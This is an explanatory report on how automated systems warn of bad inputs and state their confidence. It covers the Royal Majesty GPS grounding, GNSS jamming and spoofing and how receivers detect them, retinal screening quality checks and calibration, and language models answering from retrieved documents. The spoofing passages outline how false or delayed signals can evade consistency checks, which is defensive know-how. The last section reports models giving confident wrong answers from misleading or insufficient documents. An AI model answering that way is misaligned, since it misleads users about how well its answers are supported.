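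To avoid this, the warnings should appear equally often with right and wrong advice. They could name a factor the Recommender had mishandled when its advice was wrong, and one it had handled correctly or with a harmless error when its advice was right. Students could not then judge the advice by whether a warning appeared, but they could catch more mistakes by checking the factor it named. The group with both statements could use the labels to choose which missions to check and the warnings to decide where to begin.

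Such an experiment should also give students a second task that competes for their attention. Tatasciore and colleagues note that the studies in which graded alarms helped had included one, while their own did not.

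## Satellite navigation: a lost signal, a false signal and the accuracy the receiver reports

A satellite navigation receiver can give both input warnings and statements of its own confidence. When it loses its signal, it can report the loss, which warns the crew and the autopilot about an input they depend on. While it has a signal, it can state its confidence in its position by reporting how accurate it is, for example to within 10 metres. Neither report is sure to protect a ship. In 1995 a cruise ship ran aground although its GPS receiver had correctly reported a lost signal. Today false signals can make a receiver report good accuracy for a position that is wrong by miles.

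### A loose cable on the Royal Majesty

The passenger ship Royal Majesty left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995, with 1,509 people on board. At 22:25 the next evening it ran aground on a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but the damage cost about $2 million and the repairs about $5 million in lost revenue. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the position error to the cable between the GPS antenna and the receiver.

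The antenna cable lay unprotected on the roof of the bridge, where crew members sometimes walked, and somebody had painted over it at least twice. About 52 minutes into the voyage, its connection at the antenna separated. The signal returned briefly at 13:09, and from about 13:12 the receiver had no satellite data.

The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position and its speed and heading since then. This calculation left out wind and current, which carried the ship west-south-west at an average of about half a knot over the next 33 hours. During that time, the receiver kept giving positions along the planned route.

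The receiver indicated the change in four ways. It chirped for one second, displayed "SOL" (no satellite solution) and "DR" (dead reckoning) in small letters on a screen about three inches high, and marked the position data it sent to other equipment as invalid. It also closed a switch that could have set off an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

The screen was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers kept watch. They read its coordinates every hour to plot the ship's position, but all of them testified that they never noticed the letters. They knew what the letters meant and had seen them many times before, when something blocked the antenna for a few minutes and the displayed position jumped about. On those occasions, a loud alarm from the autopilot usually sounded too. The NTSB suggests that the officers had learned to pay little attention to the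 letters and to rely on the alarm.

### Why the autopilot kept steering by the position

Raytheon made the receiver and STN Atlas made the autopilot. The industry's data standard had no code for this type of receiver to report that it was using dead reckoning, so Raytheon's designers labelled all its positions as GPS positions and relied on the "invalid" marker to show when they were not. STN Atlas's designers expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank positions or stop transmitting, so they did not program the autopilot to read the marker. The autopilot therefore accepted the dead-reckoned positions as satellite positions.

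The autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoned position and sounded the loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. This check was useful while the receiver had satellite data. After the cable failed, both positions came from the same gyrocompass and speed log. Drift from wind and current then made both positions wrong by the same amount, so the difference between them stayed close to zero whether the ship had drifted 1 mile or 17.

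The NTSB concluded that an alarm that sounded until somebody switched it off would have alerted the officers soon after they left Bermuda. That is very likely, but they would still have had to work out how much the loss of signal mattered. The dead-reckoning position drifted at half a knot, so it was wrong by about a mile after two hours and 12 miles after a day. In open ocean, where the ship spent most of the voyage, an error of 12 miles was harmless. But Nantucket Shoals began about 17 miles west of the planned route, so a fault that was minor on the first afternoon was a serious danger on the second evening. The display showed "DR" both times. A display that read "dead reckoning for 31 hours" would have been much more useful.

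### The checks the crew missed

The officers had several other ways to check the position, but some of them only repeated it.

| Available check | What the crew did | Could it reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly plot on the paper chart | Copied coordinates from the GPS receiver | No, it used the same position |
| Map on the radar screen | Saw the ship on its planned route | No, it used the same position |
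| Autopilot's position alarm | Relied on it to sound | No, both positions used the same gyrocompass and speed log |
| Loran-C, a radio system with transmitters on land | Made no deliberate comparison | Yes, probably within the first day |
| Buoys marking the traffic lanes | Misidentified the first and never saw the second | Yes, if an officer identified them by sight |
| Depth of water | Left the alarm set to 0 metres instead of 3 | Yes, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding |
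| Radar picture of the coast | Reduced the range from 12 miles to 6 | Yes, the longer range would have shown Nantucket |

In terms of the checking rule, the hourly plot had no chance of catching this error, however carefully the officers did it. It may even have done harm, because a neat row of pencilled positions looked like confirmation.

The chief officer testified that he compared GPS with Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day, and that Loran-C put the ship about a mile southeast of the GPS position. This is hard to believe, because at the average rate of drift the ship was by then about 14 miles west of its route, and the NTSB found no evidence that Loran-C was faulty. It concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.

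The first buoy shows how a doubtful position can spoil an independent check. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target at the time, bearing and distance at which he expected the buoy marking the entrance to the traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye. The target was probably a different buoy, about 17 miles to the west. The radar was working properly and did not depend on GPS, but the chief officer used the GPS position to identify the target, so the sighting could not count as evidence that the position was right.

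A different officer was on watch after 20:00. The lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, which were on radio towers on Nantucket and not normally visible from the traffic lanes. Later they reported blue and white water ahead. The officer took no action. He also told the captain he had seen the second buoy, although he had not. He later testified that he did this because he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

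The receiver's warning did not get through to the autopilot, but that failure explains only part of the accident. The officers also overlooked the letters on a screen they read every hour, and afterwards discounted evidence from outside the ship. A better alarm would probably have prevented the grounding, but it would not have stopped the officers from habitually using one source of information to interpret all the others. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, their training and the design of the bridge equipment.

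### How a receiver calculates its position and accuracy

The Royal Majesty's receiver could detect its problem because it had lost the signal. False signals are harder to detect because of the way a receiver works.

Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time of transmission. The receiver measures the signal's travel time and multiplies it by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite. The receiver's clock is not accurate enough for this, and its error makes every distance too long or too short by the same amount. The receiver must therefore solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the clock error, and needs at least four satellites to do so. With more than four, it finds the position and clock error that best fit all the measurements.

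A simplified case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the only coordinate in doubt is how far east the ship is, and there are three satellites: one low in the west, one low in the east and one overhead. Moving the ship x metres east makes the western distance x metres longer and the eastern one x metres shorter, and leaves the overhead one unchanged. A clock error worth b metres adds b to all three. The changes in the measured distances are then

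west = x + b, east = −x + b, overhead = b,

and the values that fit best are

x = (west − east)/2 and b = (west + east + overhead)/3.

The receiver estimates its accuracy from the expected error in each distance, which is based on factors such as signal strength and the satellite's height above the horizon. If that error is 5 metres for each distance, and the errors are independent, the typical error in x is 5/√2, or about 3.5 metres. For the full problem, the typical errors are the square roots of the diagonal entries of σ²(HᵀH)⁻¹, where σ is the expected error in each distance and the table H records how each distance changes with each unknown. Receivers differ in the details, but in this basic method the accuracy figure depends on where the satellites are and how noisy their signals are expected to be, and the calculation assumes that the signals are genuine.

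In a separate test, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), the receiver checks whether the distances agree with each other. In the simplified case, it has three measurements and two unknowns, which is one more measurement than it needs. If a fault makes the western distance 60 metres too long, the best fit is x = 30 and b = 20. With these values, the changes should be 50, −10 and 20 metres, but the measured changes are 60, 0 and 0. The mismatches are 10, 10 and −20 metres, and the square root of the sum of their squares is 24.5 metres. Ordinary errors would typically give about 5 metres, so the receiver can raise an alert.

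*Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) describes this test on the mismatches as one of two main forms of RAIM. The other leaves out satellites in turn, calculates a position from each remaining group and looks for the groups that contain a fault. In the full problem, a receiver needs five satellites to detect a single fault and six to identify the faulty satellite.

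### When every signal is false

The next table applies the same formulas to signals from a spoofer, a transmitter that imitates the satellites. The ship's true position is x = 0, and the table leaves out ordinary measurement errors.

| Signals | West, east, overhead (m) | Calculated x | Reported accuracy | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All genuine | 0, 0, 0 | 0 m | 3.5 m | 0 m |
| One satellite faulty | 60, 0, 0 | 30 m | 3.5 m | 24.5 m |
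| All false, consistent with a point 1,000 m east | 1,000, −1,000, 0 | 1,000 m | 3.5 m | 0 m |
| The same, with an added delay worth 300 m | 1,300, −700, 300 | 1,000 m | 3.5 m | 0 m |

The consistency test detects the faulty satellite, which puts the ship's calculated position off by 30 metres. It does not detect the false signals, which put the position off by 1,000 metres, because the false distances all fit the same wrong position perfectly. The reported accuracy is the same in every row.

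*GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo et al., 2026) describes a receiver under attack as getting a mix of genuine and false signals (GNSS is the general term for GPS and similar systems). The consistency test can help in that case, but it only checks whether the signals agree with each other. If six false signals fit one position and two genuine ones do not, a receiver searching for the faulty satellites may well discard the genuine pair.

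The last row shows the simplest attack, in which an attacker rebroadcasts real satellite signals with a delay. The receiver counts the extra 300 metres as clock error, which shifts by a millionth of a second. *Self-Supervised Federated GNSS Spoofing Detection with Opportunistic Data* (2025) notes that a receiver with an accurate clock and a recent known location may detect such a jump. An attacker who delays each satellite's signal separately can change the calculated position without changing the calculated time.

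An accuracy figure therefore holds only if the signals are genuine. If receivers' positions are within the stated limit 95% of the time with genuine signals, and false signals are misleading one receiver in five in a given area, then positions across that area are within the limit 76% of the time (0.95 × 0.8). A captain cannot tell from the reported figure whether the ship's receiver is one of those being misled.

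### Jamming before spoofing

In jamming, the cruder form of interference, a strong transmission drowns out the satellite signals, so the receiver can no longer calculate a position and the navigation system switches to another method, according to *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025). The crew then usually knows that something is wrong.

Jamming and spoofing often occur together. In Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind*, Ramsey Faragher, director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, explains that in regions of heavy interference, jamming first makes a receiver lose the true signals. The receiver then searches for anything that resembles a satellite signal and locks on to false signals that are stronger than the noise.

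This sequence makes the ordinary loss-of-signal warning misleading. The warning appears during the jamming, when the crew has no satellite position that could mislead them, and it can clear when the false position appears. A crew near a conflict zone should treat a restored signal as a reason to check the position, at least until another source confirms it.

### Interference in 2025 and 2026

According to Faragher, interference caused two groundings and one collision in 2025, which cost nearly $100 million in total. *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026), by RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, reports research by Georgia Tech and mentions the grounding of the MSC Antonia off Jeddah in May 2025.

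The war in Iran brought a sharp increase in interference with satellite navigation. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports that, by the shipping intelligence firm Windward's count, interference disrupted the navigation of more than 1,100 commercial ships in the region on 28 February 2026. Some ships appeared to be at airports or at a nuclear power plant. Lloyd's List Intelligence logged 1,735 interference events affecting 655 vessels by 3 March, typically lasting three to four hours. The two firms' totals differ too much to be counts of the same thing, so they are better evidence of a trend than of an exact number.

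Interference now also occurs outside those waters. PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS* cites Windward's worldwide average of 5,131 jamming incidents a day in the third quarter of 2026. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) reports that interference reached the California coast late on 29 January 2026, when seven ships approaching Long Beach got on the radio.

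The International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. A separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month. One figure counts events and the other flights, so they are not directly comparable. Any count based on crews' reports probably understates spoofing, since a crew cannot report a false position it has not noticed. Shukla (2026), in *GPS Jamming Explained*, reports that India's government confirmed 1,951 cases of GPS interference between November 2023 and November 2025.

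### Detecting false signals

A receiver can use evidence besides its position calculation to detect false signals. Because a spoofer transmits from a different place than the satellites, its signals can differ from genuine ones in strength and direction, even when the distances calculated from them agree.

Kriezis, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers*, combined the total radio power a receiver picks up with the clarity of each satellite's signal. Jamming adds power and makes the satellite signals less clear. Spoofing also adds power, but the false signals are clear. With cheap commercial receivers, the method distinguished normal, jammed and spoofed conditions in data from Jammertest, a Norwegian trial with controlled interference. This is good evidence that an ordinary receiver can warn of false signals. An attacker who carefully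 matches the strength of the real signals would be harder to detect.

The direction signals come from can also help reveal false ones. Genuine signals arrive from all over the sky, so tilting an antenna strengthens some and weakens others. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) proposes looking for the different pattern that appears when every signal comes from one transmitter. An aircraft's ordinary banked turns could provide the tilt.

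Multi-sensor receivers also compare satellite positions with data from motion sensors, mobile phone masts or Wi-Fi. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks* reports that adding such sources improves RAIM overall. A sudden jump of a mile is easy to catch this way, because a ship's motion sensors will not have registered it. But some spoofers closely match the genuine signals, gradually overpower them and can then move the position slowly. A shift of half a knot, about the rate at which the Royal Majesty drifted, looks much like an ordinary current when GPS is compared with dead reckoning, but it adds up to 6 miles in 12 hours.

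Combining sensors also gives attackers a single output to target. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) cites demonstrations in which attackers manipulated a combined system's output by exploiting its timing and filtering. Many systems use satellite positions to correct their motion sensors, so a false position can gradually corrupt the sensors that should expose it.

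### What crews should compare

*Danish university researcher urges seafarers* reports that on 1 October 2026 the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency advised mariners to practise finding their position by radar, sight, the stars and dead reckoning. Radar ranges to a charted headland and bearings on a lighthouse are particularly useful near land because they fix the ship's position without a satellite signal. After its investigation in 1997, the NTSB also called for officers to use landmarks, depth soundings and navigational aids, and more than one source of position.

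Nearby ships' displayed positions are a poor substitute. Ships broadcast these positions through the Automatic Identification System, and they normally come from each ship's own satellite receiver. If two ships receive the same false signal, their displayed positions can match but both be wrong.

A detector can warn the crew when a comparison is most needed. ClassNK, a Japanese body that sets technical standards for ships, revised its guidelines on 20 October 2026 to cover systems that detect jamming and spoofing and warn the crew. An installer should also connect such a warning to the autopilot and test how the autopilot responds.

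The crew will also need another position to steer by. In June 2026 a sub-committee of the International Maritime Organization advanced draft standards for receivers that use R-mode, a backup system with transmitters on land. According to PortNews' *IMO panel moves digital navigation rules closer to approval* (2026), the drafts were due to go to the organization's Maritime Safety Committee in December.

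## Retinal screening software: rejecting a poor image and grading a usable one

Software that screens photographs of the eye can reject a poor photograph, unlike a satellite receiver, which keeps reporting a position even when it is receiving false signals. The software checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina. The damage can cause blindness, but treatment works best early, so health services try to photograph the eyes of people with diabetes regularly.

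The software usually works in two steps. A quality check tests whether the photographs are clear enough, and may return "ungradable". If they pass, a grading program reports how severe the disease is, and can attach a confidence score to that advice. The quality check is similar to a warning about the input, except that the software withholds its advice when the photographs fail.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes both steps in IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore (*Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, 2026). An operator takes two photographs of each eye. The quality algorithm checks that they show the right part of the retina and that the focus, colour balance and exposure are adequate. If they fail, it indicates whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, so the operator has some idea what to change.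 The diagnostic algorithm then looks for tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines its findings to report whether the patient has more than mild disease.

### Why a blurred photograph can get a confident grade

A grading network produces a raw score for each grade it is allowed to give. Many networks convert these scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

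p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the raw score for grade i, exp is the exponential function, and the sum covers all the permitted grades. The formula divides 100% among those grades. If "ungradable" is not one of them, the whole 100% goes to grades meant for usable images, even when the photograph is completely black.

If two grades have raw scores of 4 and 1, exp(4) is 54.6 and exp(1) is 2.7, so the first grade receives 54.6/57.3, or about 95%. The percentage depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 0 and −3 also give 95%. A blurred photograph that produces the same gap as a sharp one therefore receives the same percentage.

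Blur doesn't always produce such a large gap, and many blurred photographs will give nearly equal scores and a confidence close to 50%. But the earliest signs of retinopathy are very small, and blur can erase them. A network that has learned to associate an unmarked retina with health may then give a diseased eye a high score for "no retinopathy". The quality check is meant to catch this case, which the confidence score can miss.

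Developers can also build a quality check into the classifier by making "poor photograph" one of its possible answers. *Automatic detection of 39 fundus diseases and conditions in retinal photographs* (2021) describes a Chinese system with a class called "blur fundus" (the fundus is the back of the eye). Seven hospitals and health centres uploaded 7,529 photographs, and the system automatically returned 1,362 of them, or 18%, for retaking because it assigned them only to that class, with a probability of at least 95%. The check still depends on the developers having trained the network on poor photographs like the ones the clinics take.

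### Calibration on familiar and changed photographs

Raw softmax percentages are often too high. Developers can correct this by dividing all the network's scores by a constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax. They choose the temperature so that confidence matches accuracy on photographs kept out of training. With a temperature of 2, scores of 4 and 1 become 2 and 0.5, and the confidence falls from 95% to 82%. If the network is correct on 82% of the photographs given that confidence, the figure is calibrated for that collection.

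Suppose a clinic takes its photographs in a badly lit room, and the network is right about only 65% of those with the same raw scores. The display will still show 82%, because the temperature parameter doesn't account for the room's lighting. The developers cannot correct the parameter without graded photographs from the clinic.

Calibration can also fail when every photograph is sharp, and an image quality check would not detect the failure. Suppose half the eyes in the developers' collection were diseased, and the network's 90% confidence in disease was accurate there. Since the two groups were equal in size, diseased eyes received that score nine times as often as healthy ones. In a clinic where only one eye in ten is diseased, healthy eyes are nine times as common as diseased ones, which exactly offsets this difference. If diseased eyes look the same in both places, and healthy eyes do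 too, only half the clinic's eyes that score 90% will be diseased.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared many ways of estimating confidence on data that differed from the training data. Corrections made after training, such as temperature scaling, fell short, and some methods that combine several models did better. Combining models can help because disagreement between them lowers the average confidence. If three separately trained networks give a photograph 95%, 60% and 25%, the average is 60%. But networks trained on the same collection can share a mistake. If all three treat an absence of visible marks as a sign of health, they will agree about the blurred photograph and the average will stay high.

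Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, studied Google's ARDA software after it had screened more than 600,000 people. To monitor its accuracy, they had specialists regrade a random sample of roughly 400 photographs about once a quarter. They recommend that all makers of such software monitor and publish its performance, because new cameras, machine settings or patients can change it. To their knowledge, this was the first large published analysis of its kind for an approved eye-disease system.

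They measured how often ARDA's grades were right in their sample, but did not test whether any confidence score matched that accuracy. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) also compared grades rather than scores in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*. These studies support claims about overall reliability in the clinics they examined, but give no grounds for trusting a stated confidence of 95% on a poor photograph.

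### Detecting unfamiliar photographs

A further safeguard is a detector that estimates how much a photograph differs from the training data. It may compare the network's internal measurements of the new photograph with those of the training photographs, and flag the new one when they are far apart. The flag is separate from the confidence score, so a photograph graded with 95% confidence can still be flagged.

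The detector makes errors too. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs come from an unfamiliar type of camera, and the detector flags 80% of these and 5% of the other 900. It raises 125 flags, 45 of them false, and misses 20 unfamiliar photographs. A model's own uncertainty can serve as the detector without extra equipment, but *Trust Issues* (2020) found that it did not reliably identify unfamiliar cases in tabular medical records. That result is a reason to test such a detector in the clinic, but it doesn't prove the detector will fail there, because photographs are a different kind of data.

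A photograph from a new camera may be unlike those the network was trained on, yet still be sharp and graded correctly. A sharp photograph may also show a disease the network was never trained to recognise. *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* (Kemp, Bascaran and colleagues, 2023) compared software with a trained human grader in Dominica. Among patients with readable photographs, the software missed 12 whom the grader had classed as having sight-threatening disease. Seven of them had some other disorder at the centre of the retina, which the software was not trained to recognise.

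A photograph can also miss damage that lies outside its frame. Hunfeld and colleagues found that IDx-DR graded disease in 26 patients as milder than a full eye examination did. In 88.5% of these cases, an ophthalmologist reading the same photographs also gave a milder grade, probably because the camera had missed part of the damage. The photographs had passed the quality check, and a detector comparing them with ordinary screening photographs would not have revealed the omission either.

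### The IDx-DR trial

Abràmoff and colleagues tested IDx-DR in 2017 with 900 participants at ten primary care practices in the United States. The operators were existing staff who had never photographed an eye, and they received four hours of training. When the quality check rejected the photographs, they could retake them, up to three attempts in all. If all three failed, they used drops to widen the patient's pupils and had up to three more attempts.

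About 65% of participants passed at the first attempt, and 24% needed the drops. The software eventually graded 819 (96.1%) of the 852 people for whom expert graders had established the right answer. That share depended on the retakes and drops as well as on the software.

For the other 33 people, the software returned only "insufficient image quality". Ten of them (30%) had more than mild disease, compared with 24% of those the software graded. With so few people the difference could be chance, but the result gives no reason to treat an ungradable photograph as a sign of healthy eyes. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* (2019) cites a finding that about half of patients with ungradable photographs have eye disease of some kind.

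Among the people it graded, the software detected disease in 173 of the 198 who had it and wrongly reported it in 65 of the 621 who did not. If a clinic refers everyone with a positive or ungradable result, it sends 183 of the 208 people with disease to a specialist, along with 88 people who do not have it. If it refers only those with a positive result, it avoids 23 unnecessary visits but misses ten more people with disease.

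In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system it allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) reports the manufacturer's claim that more than 1,000 clinics use the system.

### Google's system in Thai clinics

Retakes and eye drops are harder to fit in when dozens of people are waiting. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that used Google's software. They found a conflict between the image quality the system required and what the clinics could produce with their equipment, rooms and staff.

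Before the software arrived, nurses emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches and typically had results in one to two weeks. Some sent abnormal-looking photographs by instant message and usually had an answer within days. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the whole process could take up to ten weeks, and that Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. The software could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

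The article reports that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. When the software rejected a patient's photographs, the nurse had to tell the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were particularly frustrated when they could see no sign of disease and thought the journey pointless. They also sometimes lost time retaking or editing the photographs.

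Most nurses told Beede and colleagues that they were comfortable deciding whether retinopathy was present but did not know how to judge its severity. A nurse's view that an eye looked healthy was therefore relevant evidence, but the nurse had no way to use it when the software labelled the image "ungradable". The Google team later considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases.

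In a later Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), regional retina specialists reviewed every image as a safety measure. The software was 94.7% accurate at identifying sight-threatening retinopathy. Of the 7,651 patients, 31.5% were referred because of disease, poor eyesight or an ungradable photograph. The referral figure combines these three reasons, so it does not show how much work the quality check created.

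### Rejected photographs in 2025 and 2026

Later results suggest that the Thai clinics were not unusual. In the Indian programme, staff took up to three photographs of each eye and used drops if all of them failed. Even so, ARDA rejected 20.9% of the 4,537 sampled photographs, while the specialists found 13.1% ungradable. It therefore rejected at least 351 photographs that specialists could read. The rejection rate was much higher for people over 60 (32.5%) than for everyone else (14.9%).

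Brant and colleagues explain that the strictness was deliberate, because better photographs make the grades more accurate. Among the gradable photographs, ARDA detected 97.0% of severe or proliferative disease, the most advanced stages. The programme referred everyone whose photographs the software rejected. Without those referrals, it would have detected only about 78% of such disease overall, because only four-fifths of the cases were gradable. This assumes the disease was equally common among the rejected photographs.

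Hunfeld and colleagues tested IDx-DR on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital, without eye drops and without allowing retakes after a rejection. Examiners could not photograph the retinas of 10.5% of patients, and the software rejected the photographs of another 26.1%. It graded the remaining 63.4%, compared with 96.1% in the original trial. That trial tested the same product on different patients with a different procedure, so a clinic cannot assume that it will match an advertised gradable share.

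Small pupils and cataracts, which cloud the lens, caused many of the failures. The software could grade only 32% of patients whose pupils were less than 3 mm wide. Practice also mattered. A medical student's rejection rate fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months. A clinic with a high rejection rate should therefore look at its staffing and training before it relaxes the quality check.

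Eye drops can help too. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* (2019) reports that widening the pupils reduced the share of patients with at least one ungradable eye from 31.0% to 11.4%. Human graders, not software, judged those photographs. In rare cases, the drops can cause a sudden rise in eye pressure. Hunfeld and colleagues cite a study in which this happened to two of 6,760 people.

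A lenient check, by contrast, can pass images that people cannot read. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) describes software at an Indian community health centre that graded 682 of 686 eyes. Human graders found 50 of the 686 eyes ungradable, but the software graded 46 of those 50. A clinic manager who saw only the 99% grading rate might have thought this software far better than ARDA.

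No perfect standard exists for judging such a check, because specialists disagree about which photographs are usable. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability*, human readers called between 3% and 27% of photographs ungradable. In the German study, IDx-DR rejected some images that doctors could read (5.1% of all available images) and accepted others that they could not (2.8%).

### How strict the check should be

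Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 people, 200 of whom need a specialist. The photographs are clear for 800 people, borderline for 150 and very poor for 50, and disease is equally common in each group. If the software grades every photograph, it misses 5% of the cases in clear photographs, 20% in borderline ones and 60% in very poor ones. It also wrongly refers 5%, 10% and 20% of the healthy people in those groups. The table shows what happens if the clinic refers everyone whose photographs fail the check.

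| Quality check | People with rejected photographs | Cases missed | Unnecessary referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 52 |
| Rejects very poor photographs | 50 | 14 | 84 |
| Also rejects borderline photographs | 200 | 8 | 192 |

Rejecting the very poor photographs prevents six missed cases but adds 32 unnecessary referrals, or about five for each case. Rejecting the borderline ones prevents another six but adds 108 unnecessary referrals, or 18 for each case. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the disease and on the supply of specialists. Brant and colleagues note that half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative retinopathy go blind within five years, which could justify 18 unnecessary visits. Those visits are harder to justify for a milder case that next year's screening would probably detect, especially if they delay treatment for other people.

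The increase in referrals can be large in practice. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025), a review, describes a study in which software rejected 36% of images and an ophthalmologist rejected 16%. The software classed 41% as needing referral, compared with 24% under manual grading, a relative increase of 72%.

The table also assumes that everyone attends the appointment, which makes the strict check look better than it is. Under the lenient check, the software grades the borderline photographs and correctly refers 24 of the 30 people in that group who have disease. If 90% of those 24 attend, about 22 reach a specialist. Under the strict check, the software rejects the photographs and the clinic refers all 30, but a message about a bad photograph is less alarming than a message about disease. If only 60% attend, 18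 reach a specialist.

It is hard to establish how many patients attend a follow-up appointment after the software rejects their image. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025), a review, notes that the studies it covers lack data on ungradable images, so how many patients drop out is unknown. It also cites another review, in which nearly 31 studies excluded ungradable images from their results. A health service choosing software should ask for results that count every patient, including those without a grade.

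### Withholding the grade or adding a warning

Instead of rejecting a poor photograph, software can show its grade with a warning about the image quality. The software in Dominica comes close to this. It alerts the operator to a low-quality image and prompts a retake, but can still grade every photograph. Kemp and colleagues ran it after the clinics had finished, so nobody could act on the prompts. For 52 patients, the human grader could not read the photographs of either eye. The published totals imply that the software classed 32 of these patients as needing referral and 20 as not needing it.

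Those 20 results show the danger of leaving the decision to the operator. A busy person may be reassured by "No signs of disease" and act on it despite a warning about focus. The warning also leaves the operator to work out whether the blur could have hidden the disease, which a receptionist or assistant with a few hours' training cannot judge from the photograph. Withholding the grade is therefore the safer design for such operators.

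A user with more expertise can do more with a warning. An ophthalmologist may see an obvious haemorrhage in a photograph that is too blurred to rule out smaller damage, and the patient then needs a referral despite the blur. But failing to see damage in a blurred photograph is poor evidence that there is none. A warning can therefore let an expert act on positive findings while treating negative ones as unresolved. The Thai nurses were between the less expert user and the ophthalmologist, and any rule that let them overrule the software's rejection of an image would need testing against later eye examinations.

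Abràmoff, who helped develop IDx-DR, told MIT Technology Review that AI should fit into a process where people discuss sources of uncertainty instead of simply rejecting them. One way to do this is to withhold the software's grade but send the photograph to a remote specialist. In the Indian sample, specialists could read at least 37% of the photographs that ARDA rejected. Patients with readable photographs and no serious disease would then avoid the journey, though they would have to wait for the result as they did before the software.

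## Language models answering from retrieved documents: confidence and missing evidence

Retinal screening software withholds its grade when a photograph is too poor to use. A language model that answers from documents can likewise decline when the documents do not cover the question. But it often answers anyway, and the answer reads as fluently as a well-supported one.

A language model generates text using patterns it learned from a large body of writing. That writing may be out of date or may not cover a user's question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program looks through a collection, such as a company's files or the web, for passages related to the question. The model then writes an answer from these passages. The search ranks passages by how well they match the topic, so the top passage may not contain the answer, and a false passage can rank as high as a true one.

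The user then has to find out both whether the documents contain enough for an answer and how likely the answer is to be right.

### One question, three sets of documents

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) gives the example question of who sang "I'm gonna run away from you". The right answer is Tami Lynn. The table shows three sets of documents that a search might return.

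| Documents | Enough for an answer? | Answer the documents support |
|---|---|---|
| A passage naming Tami Lynn as the singer | Yes | Tami Lynn (right) |
| Passages on the same topic, none naming the singer | No | None |
| The first passage with the name changed to Anne Archer | Yes | Anne Archer (wrong) |

With the second set, the model may still answer "Tami Lynn" because it learned the name in training. The answer would then be correct, and a warning that the documents do not name the singer would also be accurate. With the third set, there would be no such warning, and the answer would probably be wrong.

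### Measuring whether the documents are enough

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a set of documents sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, even if that answer is wrong. The definition therefore covers the Anne Archer passage, and software can apply it in practice without knowing the right answer.

Documents are insufficient to answer a question if their information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The documents become sufficient if they add that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

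The researchers labelled 115 difficult questions by hand, each with its documents, and tested whether software could reproduce the labels. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. A method that only checked whether the right answer appeared in the documents agreed 81% of the time, and it requires knowing the right answer.

They then asked several models the same 115 questions. The table shows four of them, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

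| Model | 63 questions with sufficient documents: right / declined / wrong | 52 questions with insufficient documents: right / declined / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53 / 1 / 9 | 5 / 26 / 21 |
| GPT-4o | 52 / 3 / 8 | 12 / 32 / 8 |
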